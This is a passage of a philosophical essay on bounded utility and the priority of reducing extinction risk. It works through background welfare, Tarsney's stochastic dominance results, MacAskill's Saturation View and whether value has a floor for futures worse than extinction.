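None of these curves is bounded both above and below if total welfare can be negative. So if utility depends only on total welfare, anyone who wants both bounds, as Kosonen's definition of boundedness requires, must let welfare elsewhere affect some choices. The exponential curve looks attractive in the running example because it stays between 0 and 1 when totals can't fall below zero. But it is extremely sensitive to negative totals. A total of −10^15 lives has a utility of about −10^434, so even a minuscule chance of it would outweigh any possible good.

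Views that don't depend only on total welfare can escape this result. Bounding the value of the difference humanity makes renders B irrelevant, but it can favor the prospect that is worse for the world. Russell's model, which sets separate limits for nearby and distant welfare, is bounded above and below and satisfies separability, but it makes location matter. People who think new lives add less because they repeat old ones can reply that what happened in ancient Egypt could be relevant to what remains worth creating.

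### An infinite background

The universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many good lives. If it does, and bad lives don't cancel them out, total welfare is infinite whatever anyone does. Every universe-wide bounded curve is then at its upper limit, so extinction wouldn't reduce value, saving a million people wouldn't increase it, and the priority ratio is zero divided by zero. The linear view has the same problem, because the total is infinite with or without humanity. If there are also infinitely many bad lives, the total may have no definite value.

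Tarsney and Thomas suggest a way around the problem for the views in their theorems. The theorems describe what happens as the background population grows, and people who can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe are already at the limit of that growth. It seems natural for them to apply the corresponding additive view to the part they can affect. But the additive view depends on the average or distribution of welfare in the background population, and it isn't clear how to define either for an infinite population.

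The same method works for bounded curves if we calculate the priority ratio for a finite B and let B grow without limit. In the running example, the ratio approaches a billion on the standard curve, but stays at a million on the exponential curve and half a million on the tanh curve. Someone who adopted the standard curve to avoid fanaticism would therefore, on learning that the universe was infinite, rank options exactly as the linear view does, including every long shot.

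People who merely suspect that the universe contains infinitely many good lives don't have to use this method. On a bounded curve, every option has the same utility if there are infinitely many such lives, so the choice depends only on the finite values that B might have.

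## Allowing for uncertainty about what exists elsewhere

Nobody knows B, so anyone who bounds the value of the whole universe has to average over its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The priority ratio then becomes the average utility lost through extinction divided by the average utility of the present benefit b.

Averaging over the uncertainty can raise or lower the ratio. When the uncertainty is wide and smooth, averaging makes the curve straighter, which moves the ratio towards the linear figure of a billion. But the average gives the most weight to the possible universes where an extra life matters most. On the standard curve, these are the nearly empty universes, and they move the ratio back towards a million. The result depends mainly on how likely B is to be close to zero.

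### How averaging straightens a curve

A crude curve rises in a straight line until total welfare reaches a limit L, then stays flat. If B is known, an extra life adds either 1/L or nothing. If B is unknown, an extra life adds 1/L multiplied by the probability that the total has not yet reached L. The curve averaged over the possible values of B therefore bends only as fast as that probability changes.

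Suppose L is 5 × 10^17 and B is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10^18. The probability that the total is below the limit is 0.5 before humanity adds any lives and 0.499 after it adds 10^15. Although the original curve has a sharp corner, the averaged curve is almost perfectly straight over the whole human future. The priority ratio is 999 million.

A low limit gives a different result. If L is 10^12 and the uncertainty about B is the same, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the universe is below the limit, and that chance falls to zero over the next 10^12 lives. The ratio is then 500,000.

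The result changes again if B can be negative. Suppose the crude curve also has a lower limit, at −L, and B could be anywhere from −10^18 to 10^18. An extra life now matters only if the total lies between −L and L, and the chance of that is the same before and after humanity adds its 10^15 lives. The averaged curve is therefore straight even when L is 10^12, and the ratio returns to a billion. A large number of good lives is more likely than a small number to lift the universe from the bottom of the scale to the top, somewhat as a large bloc of votes is more likely than a small one to decide an election.

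### Tarsney's results

Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proves more general results using stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value. Everyone whose utility rises with total welfare must prefer the dominant option, whether or not their utility is bounded.

His basic example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If nothing else exists, the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. This can change if there is also a background whose value is uncertain and doesn't depend on the choice. For any level of total value, a successful gamble brings the world up to that level if the background was up to two lives short, and a failed gamble takes the world below it if the background was less than one life above. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble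 dominates as long as the probability density of the background never falls by more than half within three lives.

In general, the density must not fall too steeply at the extremes, a condition Tarsney calls "large tails", and the background must be widely spread compared with the stakes. He measures the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. As this range grows, ranking options by dominance approaches ranking them by expected total welfare.

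Even a modest spread has a strong effect on ordinary gambles. Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls exponentially on both sides, with a 95% chance that the background lies within 500 lives of the centre. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 people instead, the expected value is positive above 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%, twelve times as much.

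Tarsney uses a story to show how an unrelated background could settle such a choice. Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, can have 100 years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will add a random number of years to whatever he gets, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. If the number follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years, the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 happy years. The sure option no longer guarantees those years, so he has lost his reason to choose it. The same is true for any chance of the 1,500 years above about 7%.

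This argument doesn't apply to gambles with tiny probabilities of success. Tarsney shows that for any given background there is a probability below which a gamble can't dominate a sure benefit, however large its prize. This threshold is roughly the sure benefit divided by the background's interquartile range. If the sure option saves ten people and the range is 10^9 lives, the threshold is about one in 100 million. On Tarsney's theory, people may choose any option that no other option dominates, so they may turn down gambles below the threshold without placing a bound on value.

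The table applies his condition to the running example, with a Laplace distribution for B. It gives the threshold above which a reduction in the probability of extinction dominates an action that is certain to save a million people.

| Interquartile range of B | Cut needed for dominance |
|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1 in 720 |
| 10^12 | 1 in 720,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 in 540 million |
| 10^18 | 1 in 999 million |

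In the last row, a bound makes almost no difference, however low it is. (The exponential curve is an exception, because it gives no ranking of the options when the background might be very bad.) If a cut is too small to dominate, the result depends on the shape of the curve.

But the background has to meet two conditions. First, B must have no known minimum. If B can't be below zero, saving a million people guarantees a total of at least a million lives. An attempt to prevent extinction might fail, so it doesn't guarantee that total and can't dominate. Second, B must be unlikely to fall within any one narrow range. If someone gives 10% credence to B being exactly zero, Tarsney's necessary condition implies that reducing the risk can't dominate unless it cuts the probability of extinction by more than one in eleven, however wide the rest of the distribution is.

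### The weight of nearly empty universes

That 10% credence also has a large effect on the expected utility of someone with a bounded curve. On the standard curve with K at 10^12, extinction loses 0.999 and b is worth 10^-6 if nothing else exists. If B is 10^18, extinction loses about 10^-9 and b is worth about 10^-18. With 10% credence in the first case and 90% in the second, the average loss from extinction is 0.0999, the average value of b is 10^-7, and the priority ratio is 999,000. The ratio is the same as if nothing else existed, even though 90% of the credence is on a universe full of life.

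The table shows how small the credence in an empty universe has to be before the ratio approaches the linear figure.

| Credence that B = 0 (otherwise B = 10^18) | Priority ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2 million |
| 10^-11 | 92 million |
| 10^-12 | 500 million |
| 10^-13 | 908 million |
| 0 | 999 million |

One more life adds about 10^-12 to utility in an empty universe, but only about 10^-24 when 10^18 lives already exist. Because the first figure is a trillion times the second, a credence of one in a trillion that the universe is empty is enough to give the two possibilities equal weight in the value of b. The problem gets worse if the non-empty universe contains more lives. If B were 10^24 whenever it wasn't zero, a credence of around 10^-24 would be enough.

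More gradual uncertainty gives similar results as long as B can't be negative. If B is equally likely to be 10^6, 10^7 and so on up to 10^18, the ratio is about 1.1 million. If B is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10^18, the ratio is 7 million, although the chance that B is below K is only one in a million. As a rule of thumb, the ratio is close to its value for the smallest background one takes seriously. Someone who gives 10% credence to B being 10^13 and 90% to 10^18 gets a ratio of 11 million, almost exactly the figure for a known background of 10^13.

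Moorhouse and MacAskill's case for near-linearity relies on alien civilisations being very likely. If K is 10^12, their existence would have to be far more certain than that. If K is 10^18, it hardly matters whether they exist, because a life counts for only four times as much in an empty universe as in one with 10^18 lives.

The same effect weakens the comparable result for average utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas extend their theorems to risky choices only where the background population is certain to be large enough, and they leave uncertainty about the background as an open question. In their example, an action reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. Average utilitarians who give 10% credence to a background population of 10^13 and 90% to one of 10^20 should sacrifice only about 40,000 present lives for that reduction. This is the same figure as if they were certain of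 the smaller population, and far below the 200 million if they were certain of the larger.

This gives average utilitarians some protection against a trick that Tarsney and Thomas describe. Total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy create an enormous number of small animals with welfare close to zero, then send proof to the average utilitarians of the Milky Way, who then have to act much like total utilitarians. But the trick works only if the message is extremely convincing. If the background population was 10^13 and the Andromedans claim to have raised it to 10^20, a one-in-five-million chance that the claim is false is enough to halve its effect on how much the Milky Way should sacrifice.

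### Evidence about the size of the universe

B can be small only if there is little good life elsewhere, so we need to know how many places life could begin. If the whole universe is the minimum size given earlier, it contains about three trillion galaxies. Tarsney knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit on its size. On some theories of the early universe, the observable part is a smaller fraction of the whole than a grain of sand is of the Earth.

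For a finite universe, Tarsney borrows a prior from Vardanyan and colleagues that treats every degree of curvature in a certain range as equally likely. Because a less curved universe is larger, this makes the probability density of a volume V proportional to V^(−5/3). The chance of exceeding a given size therefore falls only a hundredfold when that size increases a thousandfold, and the expected volume is infinite. Observations rule out the smaller sizes but can't distinguish among the very large ones.

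Tarsney uses this to argue that total welfare has the large tails his theorems need. He assumes that larger universes aren't much more sparsely populated than smaller ones, and that average welfare could be positive or negative. He also argues that with thin tails, people would have to be enormously more confident in one extreme total than in another that differs by a single unit, although nothing they know distinguishes the two. He adds that anyone unsure which distribution is right ends up with tails as heavy as those of the heaviest-tailed distribution they give any credence.

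These are good reasons to expect heavy tails, but the weight of nearly empty universes depends on the middle of the distribution. A distribution can have very heavy tails and still have a tenth of its probability within 10^12 lives of zero.

### How common civilisations might be

Tarsney, citing Sandberg and colleagues (2018), says the number of planets with life is very uncertain. The number of beings with welfare is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many live on each inhabited planet, especially where advanced civilisations have arisen.

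A simple calculation shows what near-linearity would require. Suppose civilisations arise independently, at the same average rate everywhere, in a universe of three trillion galaxies. At one civilisation per trillion galaxies, we should expect three elsewhere, and the chance of none is about 5%. At one per ten trillion, the chance of none is about 74%. The rate must be at least about one per 100 billion galaxies for the chance of none to fall to one in a trillion.

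With K at 10^12 and B never negative, someone would therefore have to be almost certain that the rate is at least that high. Nobody understands the origin of life well enough to be that certain. Life might depend on a chemical accident so rare that it happens once in 10^20 galaxies, and it would be rash to give this a probability below one in a trillion. A larger universe would make up for a lower rate, but on the prior above there is a 99% chance that a finite universe is less than a thousand times the minimum size. An infinite universe could contain infinitely many good lives even if life is extremely rare, but on a bounded curve that possibility doesn't affect the comparison, which depends instead on the emptier universes.

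### Past animals and a negative background

The chance that B is negative gives near-linearity better support. The earlier estimate of at least 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals doesn't show whether their lives were good or bad on the whole. Tarsney adds that even estimates of present animal numbers are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and that insects may have welfare too. He concludes that the interquartile range for total value in the universe is at least about 10^9 lives and perhaps far greater. The unknown results of other people's future choices add to the spread. If there are n such choices, similar to one's own and independent of one another, their contribution to the spread grows with the square root of n.

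To include negative totals, suppose U(x) is x/(K + |x|), which mirrors the standard curve below zero. If B is −5 × 10^14, humanity's future would take the universe from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, so losing that future means losing almost 2 units of utility. By contrast, b is worth only about 4 × 10^-12 because the curve is so flat near B. The ratio is 500 billion, which is 500 times the linear figure. Past mammals alone would produce this B if the average mammal's life was about 1/1,300 as bad as a good human life is good.

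Wide uncertainty about B on both sides of zero brings the ratio close to a billion, even if humanity is alone. If B is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10^16 and 10^16, the averaged curve is nearly straight over 10^15 lives. This near-linearity is also much less fragile than the kind based on aliens. The table shows the effect of giving some extra credence to B being zero while keeping the rest of the distribution the same.

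| Extra credence that B = 0 | Priority ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92 million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 million |

Halving the ratio here requires an extra credence of one in 10,000, compared with one in a trillion when the only alternative to an empty universe was a full one.

Even so, the probability that the background is close to zero should be far higher than 1 in 10,000. The background would be close to zero if no advanced civilisations exist elsewhere and most wild animals have too little welfare for their lives to add up to much. Many people believe both claims, and even someone who rejects them could hardly give the combination a probability as low as 1 in 100. Counting past humans makes little difference.

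Someone with K at 10^12 can therefore reasonably assume a priority ratio of between one and ten million. A higher ratio requires confidence about distant life or animal welfare that present evidence doesn't support. Someone with K at 10^18 or above should use a ratio close to a billion, whatever they believe about aliens.

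## Bounding value by variety instead of quantity

The curves considered so far depend only on total welfare, so 10^18 good lives in other galaxies would affect the value of human lives in the same way whatever those lives were like. But value might instead level off because new lives repeat old ones. Lives elsewhere would then change how much value human extinction destroys only if they resembled the lives that humanity could add.

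### Copies and near-copies

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines that scientists can scan the brains of dying young adults and let them live on as computer emulations. He asks whether running one woman's future life many times would be as good as running the lives of that many different people. No emulation knows about the others, yet Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that the copies are worth less. If an exact copy adds little, a near-copy in which one spot of colour is briefly a different shade can hardly add much more. Kent points out that if the possible lives form a compact space (one that finitely many neighbourhoods can cover, however small), a large enough population must contain lives that are almost alike.

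William MacAskill's *The Saturation View* develops a similar intuition into a theory of how good a world is. The theory came out of his work with Christian Tarsney, and they plan to write the finished paper together. Forethought, a research organisation, posted this early draft in April 2026, and MacAskill expects it to contain errors.

MacAskill starts with two futures of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most theories rank Homogeneity higher, because their rankings depend only on levels of welfare. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. He compares the choice to planning an extremely long life, which few people would spend repeating their best moment, even if they could never get bored.

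### From welfare to illumination

On the Saturation View, the possible types of experience form a space in which similar types are close together. Each experience adds intensity to its own location and to nearby ones, in proportion to its welfare. A saturation function φ converts intensity into illumination, which rises more and more slowly towards a limit of 1. Good and bad experiences have separate intensities, I⁺ and I⁻. The value of a world is

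V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

where μ measures the size of regions and C(s) is the most value available at location s. Because φ never exceeds 1, V is bounded as long as C adds up to a finite total over the whole space.

MacAskill illustrates this with a toy model, a three-by-three grid of cells that each have a maximum value of 1. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x+1), the standard curve with K = 1. An experience in one of the eight outer cells spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all adjacent ones, including diagonal neighbours. Welfare from a corner cell is therefore spread over four cells, and welfare from the middle of a side over six.

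His example has two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6, and a turquoise one with welfare −4. Suppose red and turquoise are corners, and purple is the middle of a side next to red. Red adds (3 + 5)/4 = 2 to each of its four cells, purple adds 6/6 = 1 to each of its six, and turquoise adds 4/4 = 1 to the negative intensity of each of its four.

| Cells | Intensity | Value per cell | Total |
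|---|---|---|---|
| Four reached by red and purple | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Two reached by purple only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four reached by turquoise | 1 (negative) | −0.5 | −2 |

The world's value is 2. Another red experience with welfare 8 would add only 0.33, but an experience with the same welfare in the opposite corner would add 1.67, five times as much. Endless copies of one type cannot bring the total above 6, but a varied world can approach 9.

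The central cell holds experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and these contribute to no other cell. The total value of barely good experiences can't exceed 1, however many there are. This lets MacAskill avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any utopia.

### Tiny reach and soft saturation

Two further assumptions limit how much other populations matter. The first, tiny reach, is that a single experience illuminates only a minute share τ of the space, weighted by value. A population of n experiences can therefore illuminate at most nτ of the space, and covering all of it takes at least 1/τ experiences. MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. Two small populations would then hardly ever overlap, and when they don't, their combined value is the sum of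 their separate values.

Forethought's draft applies this view to aliens and ancient Egyptians, the usual examples in arguments that lives unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence it. On this view, those lives matter to the choice only if their experiences resemble ones we might create. MacAskill finds it natural to think that if trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, something new would be worth more than another replica. Under average utilitarianism, by contrast, every past mouse is part of the background population that influences the choice, whatever its experiences were like.

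Soft saturation means that near-copies add almost their full value until there are a great many of them. In replies to readers, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill stresses that two identical blissful lives are much better than one. There are two ways to get this result. The number of copies needed to reach half the limit could be enormous, or the curve could stay straight for longer. His example of a straighter curve is

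φ(x) = x/(1 + x^h)^(1/h).

At h = 1, this is the toy model's curve. At h = 10, the curve is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its limit.

These assumptions can put the bound extremely high. In MacAskill's example, a type needs more than 10^36 replicas to reach half its limit. If there are 10^24 separate regions like that, K is 10^60 experiences, or 10^51 lives at a billion experiences each. Even 10^38 lives per century, Bostrom's figure for simulated minds, would amount to only 10^45 lives over a billion years. The view would then be practically linear for every future considered so far, so neither the bound nor aliens would matter, and the priority ratio in the running example would be a billion.

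### What extinction would destroy

The draft doesn't discuss extinction, but its formula implies that it would lose the illumination that only humanity's descendants would have added. A simplified space shows how much this loss depends on variety. Suppose the space has a million equally valuable regions that don't affect one another, and a million lives of one kind bring a region halfway to its limit. Lives spread evenly over the whole space then follow the standard curve with K at 10^12. Ordinary human lives, including the million that make up the present benefit b, cover 10,000 of the regions. The table gives the results for a future of 10^15 lives if nothing else exists.

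| Regions the future would cover | Utility lost through extinction | Priority ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Making any of these futures a billion times larger would raise its value by less than 0.1%. In the last row, 10^15 near-copies are worth no more than a million people saved today. The eight billion people now alive have a utility of about 0.0044, so losing them would be worse than losing either of the last two futures. Even counting the people now alive, only the first future would justify giving up b for Greaves and MacAskill's cut of one in 25,000.

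MacAskill says that a joyful and diverse future could still achieve only a small fraction of possible value if it contained only human-inspired lives and no AI or alien-like ones. Extinction would then destroy only that fraction, but the fraction can still be thousands of times greater than b, as in the second row.

Other civilisations can now raise or lower the priority ratio, depending on which regions they cover. The next table assumes that humanity's descendants would cover 500,000 regions, including the 10,000 of ordinary human life.

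| Where 10^18 other lives are | Utility lost through extinction | Utility of b | Priority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in regions humanity would never reach | 0.5 | 10^-6 | 500,000 |
| Spread evenly over all regions | 10^-9 | 10^-18 | 1 billion |
| Only in the regions of ordinary human life | 0.49 | 10^-22 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Everywhere except those regions | 0.01 | 10^-6 | 10,000 |

The first row gives the same ratio as an empty universe, as MacAskill wants. In the third row, the ratio is far higher than the linear figure of a billion, because ordinary human lives now repeat alien ones, while most of what humanity could become would still be new. Past people have a similar effect. If 10^11 earlier lives cover the 10,000 human regions and there are no aliens, b falls to 1/121 of its value and the ratio rises from 500,000 to 59 million.

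Nobody knows what alien experiences are like, but with 10% credence in the first row and 90% in one of the others, the ratio is between about 59,000 and 5 million, depending on which other row is used. As with uncertainty about B, the average depends heavily on the cases where ordinary lives still add something new.

Results like the third row are hard to accept, since the people saved by b gain just as much whether or not anyone has lived similar lives. MacAskill guards against them mainly with soft saturation, under which each life keeps almost all its value until there are vast numbers of near-copies. He also prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives, because counting whole lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones.

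### Variety that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. *The Reified Referent*, a forum post, describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one spends an hour having a foot massage while the other eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. Everyone enjoys the hour equally in both worlds, but the Saturation View ranks the first world higher.

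MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what people get from it. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life over endless repetition of its best moment makes some moments worse for the sake of the whole. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because the person choosing lives through all those moments, while nobody lives through both rooms. The forum post concedes that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either, but argues that the sum at least counts only what individuals feel.

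### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view comes from negative value. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, further suffering makes the world almost no worse once similar suffering is common. In the toy model, the first turquoise experience reduces value by 2 units. Once there are 10,000 of them, any number of further ones can reduce it by at most another 0.0004 in total. A single experience with welfare 0.001 in an otherwise dark central cell adds about 0.001, so it would outweigh all of those further turquoise experiences.

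He replies that any view with a lower limit has a similar problem if it maximises expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. An act would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the second case already contains enough suffering, any such view implies that we should perform the act.

With soft saturation and an enormous lower limit, the problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. This also helps with the worry of a commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Saturation View* that the suffering of factory-farmed animals would count for less than people assume. If saturation takes anything like 10^36 similar experiences, no farmed animal's suffering counts for noticeably less.

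### When everything is already lit

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type of experience may already exist infinitely many times. One reader of MacAskill's replies argues that no finite action could then add value. Forethought concedes in its draft that we may well live in such a world. One option is to accept the result, on the grounds that a fully illuminated world is perfect. Extinction would then cause no loss of value, as on the earlier bounded curves when the background is infinite.

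MacAskill leans towards a second option, which measures intensity in hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite and infinitesimal ones. Each new life then adds an infinitesimal amount, enough to break ties between worlds that are otherwise equally good. He doesn't apply this to extinction, but if every region had the same infinite intensity, the toy model's φ would give each extra life practically the same infinitesimal value. The priority ratio would again be a billion. But if someone gave an ordinary probability to some reachable region being dark, their choice would depend on that possibility whenever it favoured one option, because it outweighs any infinitesimal.

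### Who draws the map

The bound depends on a space, a measure and a set of maximum values that nobody has observed. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* argues that there may be arbitrarily many distinct good experiences, since computations can be arbitrarily complicated. The formula allows for infinitely many types, but only if C shrinks fast enough for the total to stay finite. Value is bounded because of that assumption.

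Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill has fitted the map to his own moral intuitions. MacAskill says openly that readers can treat its features "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", and he does not settle whether an independent notion of similarity could justify them. In his view, considered moral judgements can determine which kinds of variety are worth having.

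That may be a reasonable way to build a theory of value, but it gives little guidance about extinction. Someone can be sure that Variety is better than Homogeneity without knowing what share of the space humanity's descendants could reach, or how many near-copies fill a region. Depending on those two numbers, the priority ratio can be anywhere from 1 to a billion, even if nothing else exists.

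## Allowing for futures worse than extinction

The priority ratios so far are based on the assumption that a surviving humanity has a good future. But survivors could also build a civilisation with more misery than happiness, in which case extinction would prevent a bad future. Anyone with a bounded view therefore has to choose the shape of the utility curve where total welfare is negative, and that choice can turn a strong case for survival into a case against it.

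### Three ways to continue the curve

Let y be the amount by which bad outweighs good, counted in bad lives that each cancel out one good life. One formula covers the main ways to continue the curve x/(x+K) below zero:

U(−y) = −D × y/(y + DK).

D is the depth of the floor as a multiple of the height of the ceiling. If D is 1, the curve below zero mirrors the curve above it. If D is greater than 1, the worst possible world is worse than the best possible world is good. As D grows without limit, the formula approaches −y/K, a straight line with no floor, so value has only an upper limit.

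Suppose survival leads either to the 10^15 good lives of the running example or to 10^15 bad ones. The last column of the table shows how likely the bad future must be for survival to be no better than extinction.

| Curve below zero | Utility of 10^15 bad lives | Break-even chance of the bad future |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric floor (D = 1) | −0.999 | 1 in 2 |
| Deeper floor (D = 1,000) | −500 | about 1 in 500 |
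| No floor | −1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The break-even chance on the linear view is also one in two. With the symmetric curve, a 10% chance of the bad future lowers the priority ratio from about a million to 800,000, which hardly matters. If utility has no floor, the same 10% chance gives survival an expected utility of about −99, on a scale where the best possible world is worth 1.

### The infernotopia argument

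*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a floor is very implausible. It describes a "common-sense infernotopia", in which a civilisation uses all the resources of the solar system to support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. In the example, the future will go this way unless someone creates a certain technology. That technology might bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering begins, but otherwise it leads to an infernotopia with ten times as many beings.

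If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, creating the technology is better only if the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten. (The essay applies that limit to the chance of the painless end, which must be a slip, since it would mean accepting a more than 90% chance of the larger hell.) The essay calls this answer "fairly plausible" and contrasts it with intuitions about good societies, which don't seem nearly ten times better when they are ten times bigger. It adds that making an infernotopia much bigger could always make it twice as bad, and concludes that badness has no limit.

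The next step uses the size of the reachable universe, which contains about 10^22 star systems. If common-sense utopia in one system is already close to the upper limit, filling the other systems with happy people adds almost nothing. But if there is no floor, filling them all with suffering is about 10^22 times as bad as a single infernotopia. Let the utopia be worth 1 and a single infernotopia −1, and let p be the chance of the worst future. The expected value of survival is then

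(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10^22,

which is negative if p is more than about one in 10^22.

The result depends on there being no floor, a very low cap on good, and a non-negligible chance that all reachable resources go to suffering. A symmetric floor raises the break-even chance to one in two. To see the effect of the cap, suppose each star system can hold 10^18 lives over a billion years, as in the earlier estimate for common-sense utopia. The best future has 10^40 good lives and the worst 10^40 bad ones. Without a floor, the break-even chance is K/(10^40 + 2K).

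| K | Break-even chance of the worst future |
|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 in 10^28 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 1 in 4 × 10^22 |
| 10^30 | 1 in 10^10 |
| 10^38 | 1 in 102 |
| 10^40 | 1 in 3 |
| No cap | 1 in 2 |

The second row uses the K of someone who thinks the billion-year utopia achieves 80% of possible value, and roughly matches the essay's figure. The argument has little force against people with a much higher K, but they have to give up the intuition that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future.

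The premise about probability is the easiest to accept. *Beyond Existential Risk* expects that some future actors will try to maximise the good and that a much smaller but non-zero number will try to maximise the bad, and it notes that a dictator with permanent control of the world could do either. A future devoted to maximising the bad may be extremely unlikely, but nobody has evidence about spacefaring civilisations that would justify putting its probability below one in 10^22. Much less extreme figures can lead to the same conclusion. On the scale that puts common-sense utopia at 0.8, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future an illustrative value of −10,000 if there is no floor. At that value, a one in 10,000 chance of such a future is enough to support the conclusion.

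The premise that there is no floor has weaker support. With K at 10^12 and D at 10^9, an infernotopia of 10^18 bad lives lies on the nearly straight part of the curve. Someone with this floor should create the technology if the chance of the larger hell is below 10.1%, which is almost the same threshold as without a floor. The example shows that a floor would have to be deep, but not that there isn't one. The argument against any floor has to rest on the claim that one could always make a hell twice as bad, which covers worlds far larger than anyone can picture.

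The problem remains even if there are good lives elsewhere in the universe. With a background of 10^18 good lives, a bad future of 10^15 lives would leave the total well above zero, where the curve is nearly straight. The break-even chance would then be close to one in two, even without a floor. But 10^40 bad lives would outweigh that background. Because the background also leaves less value for humanity to add, the break-even chance for the worst future falls from one in 10^28 to one in 10^34.

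### What follows if survival is bad in expectation

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the result to object to the idea that a cap on value justifies focusing solely on existential risk. It observes that a cap without a floor might instead make promoting human extinction one of the best things to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise count a tendency to favour extinction against such views. They also point out that people can think an outcome more valuable and still think it wrong to choose it, for instance because it is wrong to take large risks on behalf of others.

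Even if we accept its premises, the argument doesn't establish that extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if humanity disappeared, aliens might settle this part of the universe instead, and their civilisation might be even more likely than ours to go terribly wrong.

Without a floor, the cap removes the astronomical multiplier from happiness but not from suffering, so the strongest case is for preventing terrible futures or making them less terrible. In the running example, reducing the chance of 10^15 bad lives by one in a billion is worth as much as the present benefit b. If the future is certain to be good, the chance of extinction has to fall by one in a million to match that benefit.

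### What a floor costs

A floor avoids these results but, as on the Saturation View, it means that further suffering lowers utility very little once a world is bad enough. On the symmetric curve with K at 10^12, an infernotopia of 10^18 bad lives has a utility of −0.999999, and making it ten times larger lowers utility by less than a millionth. Someone with this curve should therefore create the technology for its one-in-a-million chance of a painless end, even though it would almost certainly make the infernotopia ten times larger.

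Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar case. Suppose the world contains 10^15 more bad lives than good ones, and someone can take a gamble with a 50% chance of adding enough good lives to balance the bad ones and a 50% chance of adding more suffering. On the symmetric curve, doing nothing has a utility of −0.999. The gamble's expected utility is never below −0.5, however much suffering it might add, so it is always better than doing nothing.

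Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, makes the objection without relying on gambles. He considers views that limit the total value of good lives, and argues that no similar limit can apply to lives full of suffering. The badness of more suffering "would never decline". But he also thinks it implausible to limit only the value of good lives, so he rejects a cap with or without a floor. He prefers a view on which good lives keep their full value however many there are, but no number of much less good lives is better than many lives of some high quality. That view doesn't use a bounded curve, and Parfit says that ordinary numbers can't represent it.

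MacAskill gives the case for a floor in Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, where he discusses what happens if good has a limit and bad doesn't. Fanaticism then returns in a negative form. However much suffering an outcome contains, people should choose it for certain over a blissful future with a minuscule chance of some sufficiently greater amount of suffering. The additional suffering need not even be intense. MacAskill's most extreme example compares a billion galaxies of suffering with a billion billion galaxies of bliss. Without a floor, the suffering is better if the bliss comes with a one-in-Graham's-number chance of enough lives that are only barely bad. (Graham's number is far too large to write out in full.)

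In Wilkinson's model of the distant future, a utility function that is linear below zero gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity, so an upper bound alone doesn't make the options comparable.

MacAskill concludes that we have to choose between fanaticism, cheap suffering and giving up the rule of maximising expected value. On the formula above, the very deep floor he suggests makes cheap suffering rarer, but it also makes small chances of very bad futures count for more. Suffering starts to lose much of its weight at around DK bad lives, and survival is bad in expectation if the chance of a future near the floor is above 1/(1 + D). With K at 10^12, D would have to be about 10^28 for suffering to keep at least half its weight in utility up to 10^40 bad lives. A chance of a few in 10^28 of a future near the floor would then be enough to make survival bad in expectation.

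No value of D avoids both problems while K stays low. The problem with a floor seems easier to contain, since it arises only when someone is choosing in a terrible world or thinks they might be, whereas the problem with having no floor affects every choice about survival, because there is always a tiny chance of the worst future. This favours some floor, though not necessarily a symmetric one.

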